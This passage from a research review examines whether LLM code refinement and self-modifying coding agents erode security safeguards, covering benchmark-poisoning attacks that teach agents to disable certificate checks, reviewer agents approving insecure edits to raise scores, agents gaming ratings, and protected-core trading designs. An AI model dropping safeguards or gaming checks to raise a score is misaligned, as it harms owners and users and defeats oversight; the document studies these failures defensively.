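A second group used more programs. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, took 24 short programs in Python and Java and put each through ten rounds with GPT-4o under four kinds of request. Their main measure is the share of chains for which

V(Pₙ) > V(P₀)

where P₀ is the original program, Pₙ the final version and V the number of vulnerabilities that a scanner called Semgrep finds. By this measure, 43.7% of the 96 chains ended worse than they began. A chain that gained one minor flaw counts the same as one that gained ten serious ones.

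Requests for features again did the most damage, with 52.8% of chains ending worse, compared with 38.2% for performance and 28.6% for security. These percentages are probably approximate, since none matches a whole number out of 24 chains.

Chen and colleagues then tested newer models, counting only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. The share of chains that ended less secure was 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. The earlier figure of 43.7% included minor flaws, so the drop does not show that newer models are safer.

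The averages are less alarming than the paper's framing. Over ten rounds, the average number of serious vulnerabilities per program rose by 0.13 with GPT-5-Nano but fell by 0.01 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.13 with DeepSeek-V3. On this measure, repeated rewriting with Claude and DeepSeek left the average program about as secure as before, though it made a minority of programs less secure.

### Why an automatic scan did not solve the problem

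An obvious remedy is a static-analysis gate, which scans the code of each new version, without running it, for known insecure patterns and rejects any version that adds a finding. Chen and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-Nano. To look for damage that the scanner missed, they had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, review the code at the start and end of each chain. They call a chain's security latently degraded if the reviewer found more security problems at the end than at the start.

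| Protection | Worse according to the scanner | Worse according to the reviewer | Lines added or deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% | 54,263 |
| Scan after each round | 0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Tests after each round | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Tests and scan | 0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| Tests, scan and explicit constraints | 0% | 2.1% | 58,216 |

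With the scan in place, no chain got worse by the scanner's count, but the share of chains with hidden damage rose from 12.5% to 20.8%.

The gate missed this damage because a scanner detects bad code that is present, and a deleted safeguard may leave nothing to detect. In one case, the model was asked to simplify the code and deleted a function that validated users' input. The remaining database query still had an approved form, so neither Semgrep nor CodeQL, another scanner, reported a problem. In another case, a request for better performance led the model to write error handling that silently discarded every error. When asked for an administrator shortcut, the model created a route around a permission check. The example trading program could lose its authenticity check in the same way, since code that reads a price and acts on it looks normal.

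It is much less clear why the gate would make hidden damage more common. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may treat a passed scan as proof of safety and attempt larger rewrites. Their data give little support for this, because the model changed almost the same total amount of code with the scan as without it. Rejecting visible flaws may instead push the model towards edits whose flaws the scanner can't detect, but nobody has tested this.

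The increase may also be chance. The percentages fit 96 chains per method, which would mean 20 damaged chains with the scan and 12 without. If the scan made no difference and the chains were independent, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight. Adding tests to the scan brought the figure back to 12.5%, even though tests alone had the highest figure in the table, which is an odd pattern if scanning causes harm. The safer conclusion is that the scan failed to prevent hidden damage, and whether it added any is uncertain.

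A more recent experiment found that a scanner can help a little. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini repair its own programs for five rounds. A program passed their hidden tests only if it worked and resisted attack. With feedback from the scanner CodeQL, the pass rate rose by 6.7 percentage points. With feedback from a language model that read the code, the share of programs that the reviewing model considered secure rose by 16 points, but the hidden pass rate did not change. This task was easier than the one Chen and colleagues set, because the model was trying to fix flaws and had no competing request for speed or features.

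### Naming what must stay

Adding explicit constraints (last row of the table) cut hidden damage to 2.1%, or about two chains in 96. The difference from the unprotected chains is large enough that it is hard to attribute to chance.

The system lists the safeguards before the model edits anything. It looks for functions whose names suggest protection, such as those that begin with "validate" or "sanitize". It also traces backwards from sensitive operations, such as opening a file or querying a database, to find any function that stands between them and a user's input. This can catch a safeguard with an unusual name. Finally, it adds general rules, for instance that every database query must be parameterised. Chen and colleagues call each item on the list an anchor.

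The model then proposes an edit, which has to pass four checks:

1. The program still passes its tests.
2. The scanner finds no new vulnerabilities.
3. The edit stays within a limit on added and deleted lines.
4. The important anchors are still there.

If an edit fails, the system records why and lets the model try again. If the retries run out, it keeps the old version. For the trading program, an anchor might require every price to pass the authenticity check before reaching the forecaster. The edit that removes the check would then fail, no matter how much it raised simulated profit.

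With this protection, the system completed 77% of the requested changes, while the unprotected model completed all of them. Some of the improvement might therefore come from making fewer edits. That can't explain all of it, because the version with only tests and a scan changed even less code and still had hidden damage in 12.5% of chains. Chen and colleagues tested the parts of their system separately, but they reported those results using the scanner's count, so how much the anchors contributed to the 2.1% is uncertain.

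Anchors protect only what the system recognises as a safeguard. The published examples include input validation and permission checks, and a position limit might not match any of them. The system may also lower an anchor's priority or turn a strict requirement into a warning if edits repeatedly violate the anchor and are eventually accepted. A loop with a persistent incentive to remove a particular check could weaken its protection this way.

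### Lost safeguards or growing complexity?

Long, complicated programs tend to have more flaws than short ones. If each round adds code, vulnerabilities could accumulate even if the model never gives up any security for speed. This would still be bad for the owner, but the process would differ from the one in the trading scenario.

Shukla and colleagues found some support for this. They measured complexity by the number of separate paths through the code, and its growth correlated with the number of vulnerabilities (r = 0.64). On average, a 10% increase in complexity went with 14.3% more vulnerabilities. Even after controlling for complexity in a regression, requests for efficiency and features still predicted more vulnerabilities. The analysis appears to treat all 400 versions as independent, although each is a rewrite of the one before, so these estimates are less precise than they look.

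Chen and colleagues measured the amount of code changed and found that it correlated only weakly with degradation, between 0.07 and 0.16 depending on the request. This is weak evidence against the complexity explanation, because a large edit can make a program simpler.

Both explanations fit parts of the memory-management chain. Removing the bounds checks made the code simpler and less safe, which growing complexity can't explain, while the flaws in the home-made memory system came with added code. Neither study reports how many vulnerabilities came from deleted safeguards and how many from new code. That breakdown would be the most useful missing number, because the remedies differ. A firm can limit complexity by capping the size of its program, but a cap wouldn't stop a loop from deleting a check, and might even encourage it.

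Safeguards can also get lost in a large rewrite. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) studied code that sets up cloud services. A language model wrote the code, a scanner and a syntax checker reported errors, and the model tried to repair them for up to five rounds. Rounds that broke a previously passing security check changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for other rounds. In 79% of the rounds with a broken check, the model had restructured the code, for example by adding or removing whole blocks. Agyekum and Santos conclude that security settings were lost during the restructuring.

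### Does this happen with current models?

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no repeat of either GPT-4o experiment with a current leading model. Agyekum and Santos describe their study as a conceptual replication of Shukla and colleagues' work, but it uses Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 2024 version of Mistral Large, and they call for tests with newer models.

Their results are milder. Of 5,968 repair histories, 13.8% included at least one security check that passed and then failed. Under a stricter count, the figure was 3.3%. The counts differ because one check can apply to several parts of a system. If a rewrite leaves one of two storage areas unencrypted, only the looser count includes it, because the check still passes for the other area. Agyekum and Santos regard 3.3% as the more defensible figure, but an attacker needs only one unencrypted storage area.

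Of the broken checks, 36.6% passed again in a later round. The average pass rate rose from 73% before any repairs to 83% after the fourth round, though the set of programs changed between rounds as some finished. The feedback here included security, so these results fit the idea that repeated editing mostly improves what the feedback measures.

*PRECEPT* (2026) examines a related question, whether coding agents that have fixed a vulnerability introduce another of the same type in later tasks. It studies what agents retain from experience and does not repeat the refinement experiments.

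Better models may well preserve safeguards more reliably, since a model that can identify what a bounds check is for could look for speed elsewhere. The existing refinement studies can't show whether they would still do so if a score rewarded removing those safeguards.

### Who counted the vulnerabilities?

All these results depend on a person or tool recognising vulnerabilities. Le and colleagues tested common detection methods on cases already known to be secure or insecure. CodeQL missed 66% of the insecure cases and wrongly flagged 18% of the secure ones. GPT-5.2, judging from source code alone, missed 28% and wrongly flagged 50%. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, reports that studies relying only on static analysers overestimate security by a factor of 7 to 21. It also notes that the main studies of security in generated code use models no newer than GPT-4o.

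Shukla and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because they combined several scanners with manual review. Chen and colleagues relied on a model reviewer for their hidden-damage figures. They argue that comparing the same program before and after cancels out much of the reviewer's bias, which is true if the bias is constant. If the reviewer raises more false alarms about longer programs, growth alone would look like damage. Chen and colleagues confirmed their three illustrative cases by hand, but not the overall rates.

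### Asking for speed and selecting for it

The largest difference between these experiments and the trading scenario is that the experiments did not select code by a performance score. Shukla and colleagues asked for faster code, but each output became the next input whether or not it ran faster. The unprotected chains in the other GPT-4o experiment worked the same way. The studies therefore measure what a language model tends to do when asked to improve code, not the effect of selecting code for performance.

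Selection could make the code more or less secure. A loop that kept only measurably faster rewrites would discard many careless ones, including some that happened to break a safeguard. But it would keep a version without bounds checks if that version ran faster.

Le and colleagues did test selection by a score, one meant to include security. They trained two small coding models by reinforcement learning, with half of the reward based on passing ordinary tests and half on an automatic judgement of security. For the smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, they tried two judges, a static analyser and a trained scoring model. In both cases the reward kept rising while performance on hidden tests eventually fell. The final pass rates were 39% with the static analyser and 29% with the scoring model.

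Training with a third judge, which attacked each program with hostile inputs and checked how it behaved, led to a better pass rate of 49%. The hidden tests required programs to both work and be secure, so lost functionality may explain part of the decline under the first two judges.

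## Do agents that rewrite themselves acquire and keep vulnerabilities?

In the experiments on refining code, a language model rewrote a separate program while the model and its instructions stayed the same. A self-modifying agent edits its own harness, so a bad edit can affect everything it writes afterwards, including its next edit to itself. Researchers have studied this mainly in coding agents, which already have the skill to edit themselves. Most of the relevant work involves three such agents, none of which trades.

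### Three agents that edit themselves

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
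2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a set of programming tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts the programming tasks, and its success rate becomes its score.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

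The last step is different in the example trading program, which discards any edit that doesn't raise its score. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a harmful edit can survive even if it doesn't raise the score. In one run, the best agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a second benchmark, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The edits were mostly sensible engineering, such as viewing a file by line numbers instead of all at once, or making several attempts and choosing the best. They also improved results with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the run, the original agent solved 19% of tasks and the edited one solved 59.5%. A flaw in the harness could presumably carry over to other models too.

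The agents can't edit the archive or the rule for picking parents. Zhang and colleagues warn that changes made only to raise a benchmark score might introduce vulnerabilities by accident. They monitored their own agents' performance and code changes and found no harmful behaviour, but this is weaker evidence than tests for particular vulnerabilities. The system's developers reported that in a separate experiment the system gamed its score instead of doing the task better.

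The second of the three agents that Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno tested in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* is the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). It improves itself by adding written instructions for the part that writes code. Three language-model reviewers comment on each change before it takes effect. Each generation modifies the best-scoring version so far, and SICA keeps no branching archive.

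Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, has a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that improves it. The meta agent can rewrite both the task agent's instructions and its own. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on evolving optimisation methods, describes this as going further than the Darwin Gödel Machine because the procedure for making changes is itself editable.

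### Weaknesses that need no attacker

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for cases where an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended harm. One of the paper's experiments tested agents that write, save and reuse tools.

They built 25 cases, each aimed at a different type of vulnerability. In each, the agent received two similar tasks in a row. The first was harmless, and the agent might write a tool to complete it. In the second, security could matter. For example, the first task might be to unpack an archive into a given folder, and the second to unpack another archive that might contain a file whose path points outside the folder. A tool that didn't check paths could then overwrite a system file. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the agent had acted unsafely in the second task and whether the fault lay in the saved tool or in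 how the agent used it.

| Model | Unsafe overall | Saved tool was unsafe | Tool was safe but use was unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |
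| Average | 65.5% | 34.5% | 31% |

The rate of over 76% given in the paper's introduction, and repeated in Lin and colleagues' security survey, is the result for the worst single model. The differences between models are also small, since each case accounts for four percentage points. The model with the lowest rate was also the judge, so its judgements may have been biased in its own favour.

The most relevant result for self-modification is that the agent had saved an unsafe tool in 34.5% of cases. No attacker had influenced the agent when it wrote the tool, and the tool hadn't been chosen for its score, so the result is evidence of carelessness rather than optimisation pressure. An agent that wrote fresh code for every task might make the same mistakes just as often, but a mistake in a saved tool can affect many later tasks.

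In a second experiment, which had a clearer comparison, Shao and colleagues gave agents written histories of past actions and the feedback they had received, then a new request. The 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Leading models often copied whatever had earned good feedback, and in more than 60% of cases this went against the interests of the user or the business. Without the histories, the rate was zero for every model.

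In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent behaved acceptably for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. Its rate of unsafe answers jumped by round 60. This is close to the trading scenario, because anyone who discovered the habit could collect money they weren't owed. The agent learned the habit from a rating that accurately reflected the customer's satisfaction but didn't measure whether the refund was justified.

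Shao and colleagues also tested AFlow, a system that searches for better ways to organise the steps of a coding agent. The search ran for 20 rounds and scored each design only on ordinary programming problems. The agent refused 36.3% of requests for harmful code before the search and 5.6% afterwards. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

The winning design looked harmless. It generated three answers and tended to choose the most detailed one. More detail usually makes for a better answer to a programming exercise, but when someone asks for malicious software, the most detailed answer is often the one that works. The agent lost refusals as a side effect, because the score did not measure them. This was one search with one model, though, and it produced an agent that outsiders can misuse, which is different from one that loses its owner's money.

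Agents were also poor at rejecting dangerous tools made by other people. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, the most careful of six models rejected only 7.28% of the copies. That model rejected 69% when told to assess safety first.

ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency without instruction during its training, is a different kind of case because it did not modify itself.

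### Tasks that force an agent to drop a check

In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a weakness to the programs it translates. It also adds this behaviour to any new copy of itself, so rebuilding the compiler from clean source code doesn't remove it. Roesner and Kohno asked whether something similar could happen to a self-modifying agent if an attacker controlled only the benchmark it practised on.

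Their main experiment concerned website certificates. A secure website presents a certificate to prove its identity when a program connects. A program that doesn't check the certificate can't tell the real site from an impostor, who could read or alter the data. The example trading program's authenticity check has the same purpose.

Roesner and Kohno wrote five programming tasks that involved fetching data from a secure server. In the poisoned version, every test server had a certificate it had issued to itself, which a careful program rejects, so only code with the certificate check switched off could pass. The clean version was identical except that the certificates were valid. Nothing in the scoring referred to security, and the poisoned tasks looked fairly ordinary, since engineers sometimes switch off this check for internal servers.

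After several generations of self-modification, each agent attempted ten new tasks three times each. The tasks involved public websites with valid certificates, so the agents had no reason to drop the certificate check. The table shows the number of insecure solutions out of 30 for each run.

| System | Language model | After poisoned tasks | After clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
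| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0, 0 | none reported |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | none reported |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |

The agent switched off the check every time in seven of the eleven poisoned runs and never in the other four.

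The ten new tasks were all variations on fetching a web page, so the result of 30 out of 30 makes the habit look more widespread than it was. Roesner and Kohno added five tasks in which a secure connection was incidental, such as installing a software package or finding a city's coordinates. The affected agents still wrote insecure code in 10 to 15 of 15 attempts, while the original agents never did. The insecure code did what the task asked, so it would have passed an ordinary test.

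The habit took different forms. The Darwin Gödel Machine wrote itself a tool that produced ready-made code with the certificate check turned off. SICA and Hyperagents wrote themselves instructions. Some of these instructions sounded reasonable, such as advice to allow for self-issued certificates when needed, but the agents then applied them to every secure connection.

### Where the attack failed

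In early trials with its original prompt, the Darwin Gödel Machine never produced the kind of tool the attack needed. That prompt calls for general improvements to the agent's coding ability and discourages features that suit only one kind of task. To make the attack work, Roesner and Kohno removed the discouragement and added a suggestion to write tools that generate reusable code. They say a real attacker could not have done this. The attack worked on SICA and Hyperagents, whose prompts are more open-ended, without such changes.

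The language model mattered too. With gpt-oss-120b, one run produced a tool that left the check off by default, but the agent never used it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to the failing tests in one run by writing a tool that looked for trusted certificates, and in another by making the insecure option available only on request. The same model adopted the insecure habit in every SICA and Hyperagents run, so a model that behaves safely in one harness may not do so in another.

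In the runs with Qwen, all three of SICA's reviewers endorsed switching off the check everywhere because they saw it as a way to raise the score. In the run with Claude, the agent itself called this bad security practice and proposed limiting it, but the reviewers asked for simpler wording, and the original instruction stayed.

Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer and told it to veto anything insecure. In the first generation, it approved the change, partly because strict checking would make the agent fail its tests. Half of the agent's solutions to the new tasks were then insecure. In the next generation, the same reviewer objected, and all the solutions were safe. This was only one trial, but it suggests that a reviewer that knows the agent's score can come under the same pressure to score well.

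Other weaknesses spread less reliably. Roesner and Kohno screened five types in the modified Darwin Gödel Machine, using two models. For each model, they ran the improvement step 40 times on a log of the agent's work and counted how many of the proposed tools contained the weakness.

| Weakness | Proposals containing it, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Certificate check switched off | 21 |
| Hidden command that returns every record | 16 |
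| Running untrusted text as code | 3 |
| Unchecked redirects to other sites | 2 |
| Missing check on who may see a record | 0 |

The last of these is the closest to the trading example, because the weakness is a check that the program leaves out. The agents left it out in all 20 attempts when solving the poisoned tasks. But the tests passed with or without the check, and the improvement step never turned the omission into a tool. This result covers only one stage of the process, so it can't rule out the gradual loss of safeguards that the score doesn't measure, but it gives some reason to doubt that such a loss happens quickly.

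The hidden command passed the screening but rarely remained at the end of a full run. Even when the tests required the command, only one run produced an agent that inserted it into new code, and that agent did so in 12 of 30 attempts.

Two later benchmarks were more successful. The first supplied the wrong keys for verifying digital signatures, so an agent could read the signed data only by skipping verification. All three systems learned to do this to some degree, skipping verification on new tasks in 43, 15 and 35 of 48 attempts each. The second encouraged an unsafe way of loading configuration files. The Darwin Gödel Machine adopted it completely, while SICA and Hyperagents often used a less dangerous method that was still weaker than the standard one.

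### Clean tasks did not remove the habit

Roesner and Kohno took one affected agent from each system and let it keep modifying itself for up to ten more generations on four different sets of tasks. They then counted how many of 30 solutions were insecure, as before.

| Tasks used for further self-modification | Darwin Gödel Machine | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
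| The clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark with a certificate task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks written to penalise this weakness | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean tasks had almost no effect because they gave the agents no reason to change. When a certificate is valid, code that ignores it works as well as code that checks it, so the habit of ignoring certificates did not affect the score. The earlier analysis predicted that a safeguard with no effect on the score could disappear unnoticed. For the same reason, a weakness with no effect on the score can stay indefinitely.

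The security benchmark's failure is more worrying because it did include a test for this weakness. The test's task did not mention secure connections, and without that cue the agents passed about half the time. There was therefore little selection pressure against the instruction that caused the problem, and it continued to affect tasks that did mention secure connections.

Only the tasks written with knowledge of the weakness worked, to varying degrees. Hyperagents deleted its bad instruction. SICA rewrote the instruction to apply only to self-issued certificates. The Darwin Gödel Machine wrote a safe tool but kept the unsafe one and still sometimes used it. A firm that didn't know which weakness its agent had acquired could not have written these tasks.

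### Could a careless test have the same effect?

Roesner and Kohno studied a deliberate attack, whereas the trading scenario has no attacker. But the agent responds to which code passes the tests, regardless of the test writer's motive. An engineer who set up a test server with a self-issued certificate to save time would put the same pressure on the agent. This is an inference from how the attack works, and the experiments did not test it.

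A trading firm could make a similar mistake. Suppose its backtest replays old prices without their original digital signatures. The authenticity check would reject every price, so the program would never trade and its simulated profit would be zero. Removing the check would raise that profit to whatever the strategy can earn, which is a much stronger incentive than a slightly faster response. An engineer would probably notice that the program had stopped trading and repair the backtest, but a self-improvement loop with access to the check might remove it first.

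There are two reasons for caution about this inference. Every task in the poisoned set forced the agent to drop the check, and Roesner and Kohno leave open whether the effect would survive if those tasks were a small part of a larger benchmark. A single misconfigured server might therefore have no effect. The unsigned price feed is a worse case because it would affect every simulated trade. Roesner and Kohno also found in early trials that benchmarks were more effective when they forced the weakness than when they merely included it, so it is uncertain whether an agent would learn the same habit from a small gain in speed.

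The clean runs are evidence against the broader claim that self-modification creates weaknesses by itself. Eight clean runs in the certificate experiment produced 240 solutions to the new tasks, and none switched off the check. Four more clean runs were tested for the hidden command, and none produced it. The agents rewrote themselves repeatedly in all these runs, and most of the changes were harmless improvements to how they worked.

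This evidence is narrower than the number of solutions suggests. Solutions from the same run share the same edits, so the number of runs, eight, is a better measure of the sample size. Even if each clean run had a 31% chance of producing the habit, all eight would avoid it about one time in twenty. In one of the eight, the agent made a tool with an option to skip the certificate check, but the option was off by default and the agent never used the tool on the new tasks.

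Roesner and Kohno also chose weaknesses that the models did not already produce on clean tasks, because they could not otherwise have attributed insecure code to the poisoning. As a result, they checked the clean runs for weaknesses that were unlikely to appear. Their screening found other weaknesses that appeared without poisoning. With gpt-oss-120b, for instance, the original agent left out the check on who may see a record in 6 of 10 clean attempts.

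This helps explain why Shao and colleagues found unsafe tools in about a third of their cases, while no insecure solutions appeared in the clean runs. Shao and colleagues looked for 25 types of vulnerability, some of which language models often introduce. An agent that modifies itself seems likely to store the mistakes its model already tends to make. It probably needs some pressure from its score to acquire one that the model normally avoids.

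Neither study measured what happens when an agent can earn a higher score by removing a safeguard that slows it down. In the clean certificate tasks, an agent gained nothing by switching off the check.

### Safeguards inside editable code

On that missing case, Lin and colleagues argue more generally that an agent that can edit its own improvement procedure can rewrite both the program that enforces a rule and the program that has to obey it. In ordinary software, these programs are separate, and the second can't edit the first.

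Selection can therefore remove a safeguard in editable code, just as it removes the example program's authenticity check. Lin and colleagues apply this argument to the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents edit their own code. They also apply it to saved tools, where they expect versions without input checks to displace slower versions that have them.

They also describe a slower route, in which each generation might weaken a safeguard by too little to alarm anyone. A trading program that raised its position limits by 5% in each of 20 generations would end with limits about 2.7 times as high. A reviewer who compared each version only with the previous one could miss the increase, but a comparison with the first version would make it obvious.

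The argument is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about attributes that a score leaves out. It is sound, but only if the safeguard actually lowers the score and sits in code the agent can change. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its archive or its rule for picking parents, so the argument wouldn't apply to a safeguard placed there. That doesn't establish how well such a protected core works in practice.

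Lin and colleagues also rate the threats to self-modifying agents. They divide an agent into five parts and its cycle of change into five stages, which gives 25 combinations. They rate 17 of these critical, meaning that no effective defence exists, and 7 high. Only one has even a partial defence. The ratings are expert judgements based on theoretical analysis and do not measure how often anything goes wrong.

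The survey's measurements concern planted attacks. Lin and colleagues tried 40 of them on two popular open-source assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on GPT-5. Hermes learns from its conversations by writing new skills as executable files, which it doesn't scan. It stored all 40 attacks as skills this way. When the same material arrived by the route that Hermes does scan, the scanner stopped one of the 40 attacks.

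OpenClaw held all 40 for a person to approve. Lin and colleagues count these as blocked, which assumes that the person would reject them. The comparison is good evidence that a system shouldn't trust code just because it wrote it, but it doesn't measure how often safeguards disappear when nobody is attacking.

Lin and colleagues also expect agents to keep dangerous abilities permanently once they acquire them, because selection rarely favours losing a useful tool. Roesner and Kohno's results only partly support this. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its unsafe tool after writing a safe one, but Hyperagents deleted its unsafe instruction within five generations once its tasks penalised the behaviour.

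## What stops a self-modifying trading system from weakening its own safeguards?

A firm that lets a trading system edit itself can protect a safeguard in three main ways. It can make the safeguard count towards the score the system tries to maximise, put it where the system can't edit it, or test every edit before the new version trades. There is a good case for combining these remedies because they fail for different reasons.

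### Scoring, locking and testing

The firm could make the score reflect the example program's authenticity check by mixing forged prices into the backtest, so that a version without the check loses simulated money. If the firm includes too few forgeries, the search still removes the check, and if it includes too many, the program keeps a slow check that costs more than it saves. The search may also replace the check with a faster rule that catches only the forgeries in the backtest, much as Byrd's agent may have learned to avoid his spoofing detector. Weaknesses that nobody has thought of would still not count in the score.

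The firm could run the check on a separate machine that the loop has no permission to change. Nobody would then need to estimate what the check is worth, because the loop couldn't remove it even if doing so would raise profit. But the loop couldn't improve the check either, so an engineer would have to update the code if the exchange changed the format of its messages. This remedy fails when an edit bypasses the separate machine. For example, the loop might add a faster price feed that doesn't pass through that machine. The check would still run correctly, but only on the old feed, which the program no longer uses.

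The firm can let the loop edit anything and reject versions that fail its tests. Testing takes time and computing power, and it catches only the faults that the tests look for, which is why explicit security constraints did better than the static-analysis gate. Reviewers can also fail. SICA's review committee approved unsafe edits that raised the score.

Rare faults take a lot of testing to catch. Suppose an edit causes a dangerous trade on one morning in 100. A test on 20 past mornings would miss it 82% of the time. The firm would need to test 299 mornings for a 95% chance of catching it.

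### What Steward can and can't edit

*Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes Steward, a trading system that relies mainly on a protected core. Nine language-model agents manage a portfolio chosen from 80 US stocks and 21 exchange-traded funds. Four of them analyse news, company filings, economic statistics and prices. A Portfolio Manager decides what share of the account to put in each stock, and a Risk Manager approves, changes or rejects the plan. A Position Reviewer decides what to sell, and an Evening Analyst grades the day's trades. Once a quarter, a Meta Reflector studies 90 days of results and proposes changes to the other agents' written instructions (prompts).

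The Meta Reflector can propose changes to the prompts of the four analysts, the Portfolio Manager and the Evening Analyst. It can only add or remove short entries in a marked section of each prompt. It can't change the prompts of the Risk Manager or the Position Reviewer. It also can't change its own prompt, so Steward does not rewrite its own improvement procedure.

The protected core also includes all the code that turns a plan into orders. The Portfolio Manager may ask for up to 20% of the account in one stock, but this code decides how many shares to buy. It sets a stop, a price at which the system will sell to limit its loss, and limits the purchase so that selling at that price would lose no more than 0.5% of the account. In a $100,000 account, that is $500. A stock bought at $100 and sold at a stop of $95 would lose $5 a share, so the code would buy at most 100 shares for $10,000,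 even if the Portfolio Manager had asked for $20,000.

A set of hard rules then blocks any purchase that would:

- take one position above 20% of the account, or one sector above 40%;
- take total net holdings above 90%, or cash below zero;
- go through without a stop;
- follow a loss of 3% or more on the same day.

Every 30 minutes during the trading day, a circuit breaker that uses no language model checks the day's loss. If the loss has reached 3%, the breaker cancels open buy orders and sells everything.

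The Meta Reflector can't change any of this because it has no access to the files. It can only act by filling in a form, and the field for the target agent accepts six names. The Risk Manager isn't one of them, so a form that named it would be invalid. This is a strong barrier for an agent that can only fill in forms, but a coding agent such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which can run commands and edit files, might add the Risk Manager to the list unless the operating system prevented it.

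### The gate on proposed edits

Ordinary code checks each proposal against twelve rules before it takes effect. An entry can have at most 300 characters, and its justification must cite a number from the trading record. The code rejects entries containing absolute words such as "never", "always" and "override", because they might conflict with the hard rules. It never alters text that people wrote. It logs every decision and saves each quarter's edits together so that an engineer can undo them in one step.

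The gate also rejects near-repeats. If A and B are the sets of words in two entries, it calculates their Jaccard similarity,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of words they share divided by the number of different words they contain between them. Two entries that share six words out of ten score 0.6, which is enough for the gate to reject the newer one.

None of these rules depends on what an entry means. The invented entry "Treat bearish economic news as noise unless two sources confirm it" could pass, though it would make the Portfolio Manager less careful. "Never buy when the price data are old" would fail because it starts with "Never".

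The gate could also discard a useful warning. Each agent can hold ten learned entries, and adding an eleventh removes the oldest. The Meta Reflector may propose three entries a quarter, so if all of them went to one agent, the first warning could disappear within a year.

### Replaying old decisions

Feng and colleagues use replay to test whether an edit has any effect. Steward stores the input and output of its language-model calls, so the researchers can run the same input through the old and new prompts and compare the decisions. They also rerun the old prompt, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. An edit has a measurable effect only if it changes the decisions by more than this variation.

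In the first editing cycle, at the end of June, the Meta Reflector found that 14 of 20 purchases graded as mistakes were made despite a strong warning in the news. To make the system more cautious, it proposed that the Portfolio Manager take such warnings into account when deciding how much to buy. The gate rejected the proposal because it had 282 characters and the limit was then 200.

The replay suggests this did no harm. For the mornings of the mistaken purchases, the system still proposed ten of the stocks in question when given the old prompt, and with the new prompt it kept eight of them at nearly the same size. The changes were no larger than normal variation.

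People raised the length limit to 300 before the next cycle, which would have let the rejected proposal through. Steward can't loosen its own gate, but its operators can, and they may be tempted to when the gate rejects a proposal that sounds sensible.

The second cycle, on 30 September, applied a change. The Meta Reflector detected that the Evening Analyst kept listing the same missed opportunities without acting on them. It proposed that after three such evenings, the analyst should recommend either buying or waiting and name any obstacle. The gate accepted this 185-character entry.

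Feng and colleagues then replayed ten evenings on which the new instruction applied, twice with the edit and twice without it. The analyst followed the prescribed form in 5 of the 20 replays with the edit and in none of the 20 without it. If the replays were independent, chance alone would put all five in the group with the edit about one time in 42. But the analyst named no more of the repeated misses than before (25 of 64, against 26 of 64), because its input doesn't include a count of how often it has already listed a stock.

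This replay ran after the edit had taken effect, so it could not have blocked a harmful edit. Feng and colleagues suggest making replay part of the gate. The test would still have limited power to detect rare faults, because the whole trial provided only 102 mornings to replay. Like a backtest, replay on recorded inputs also has a blind spot for forged prices.

### What happened in 102 days of trading

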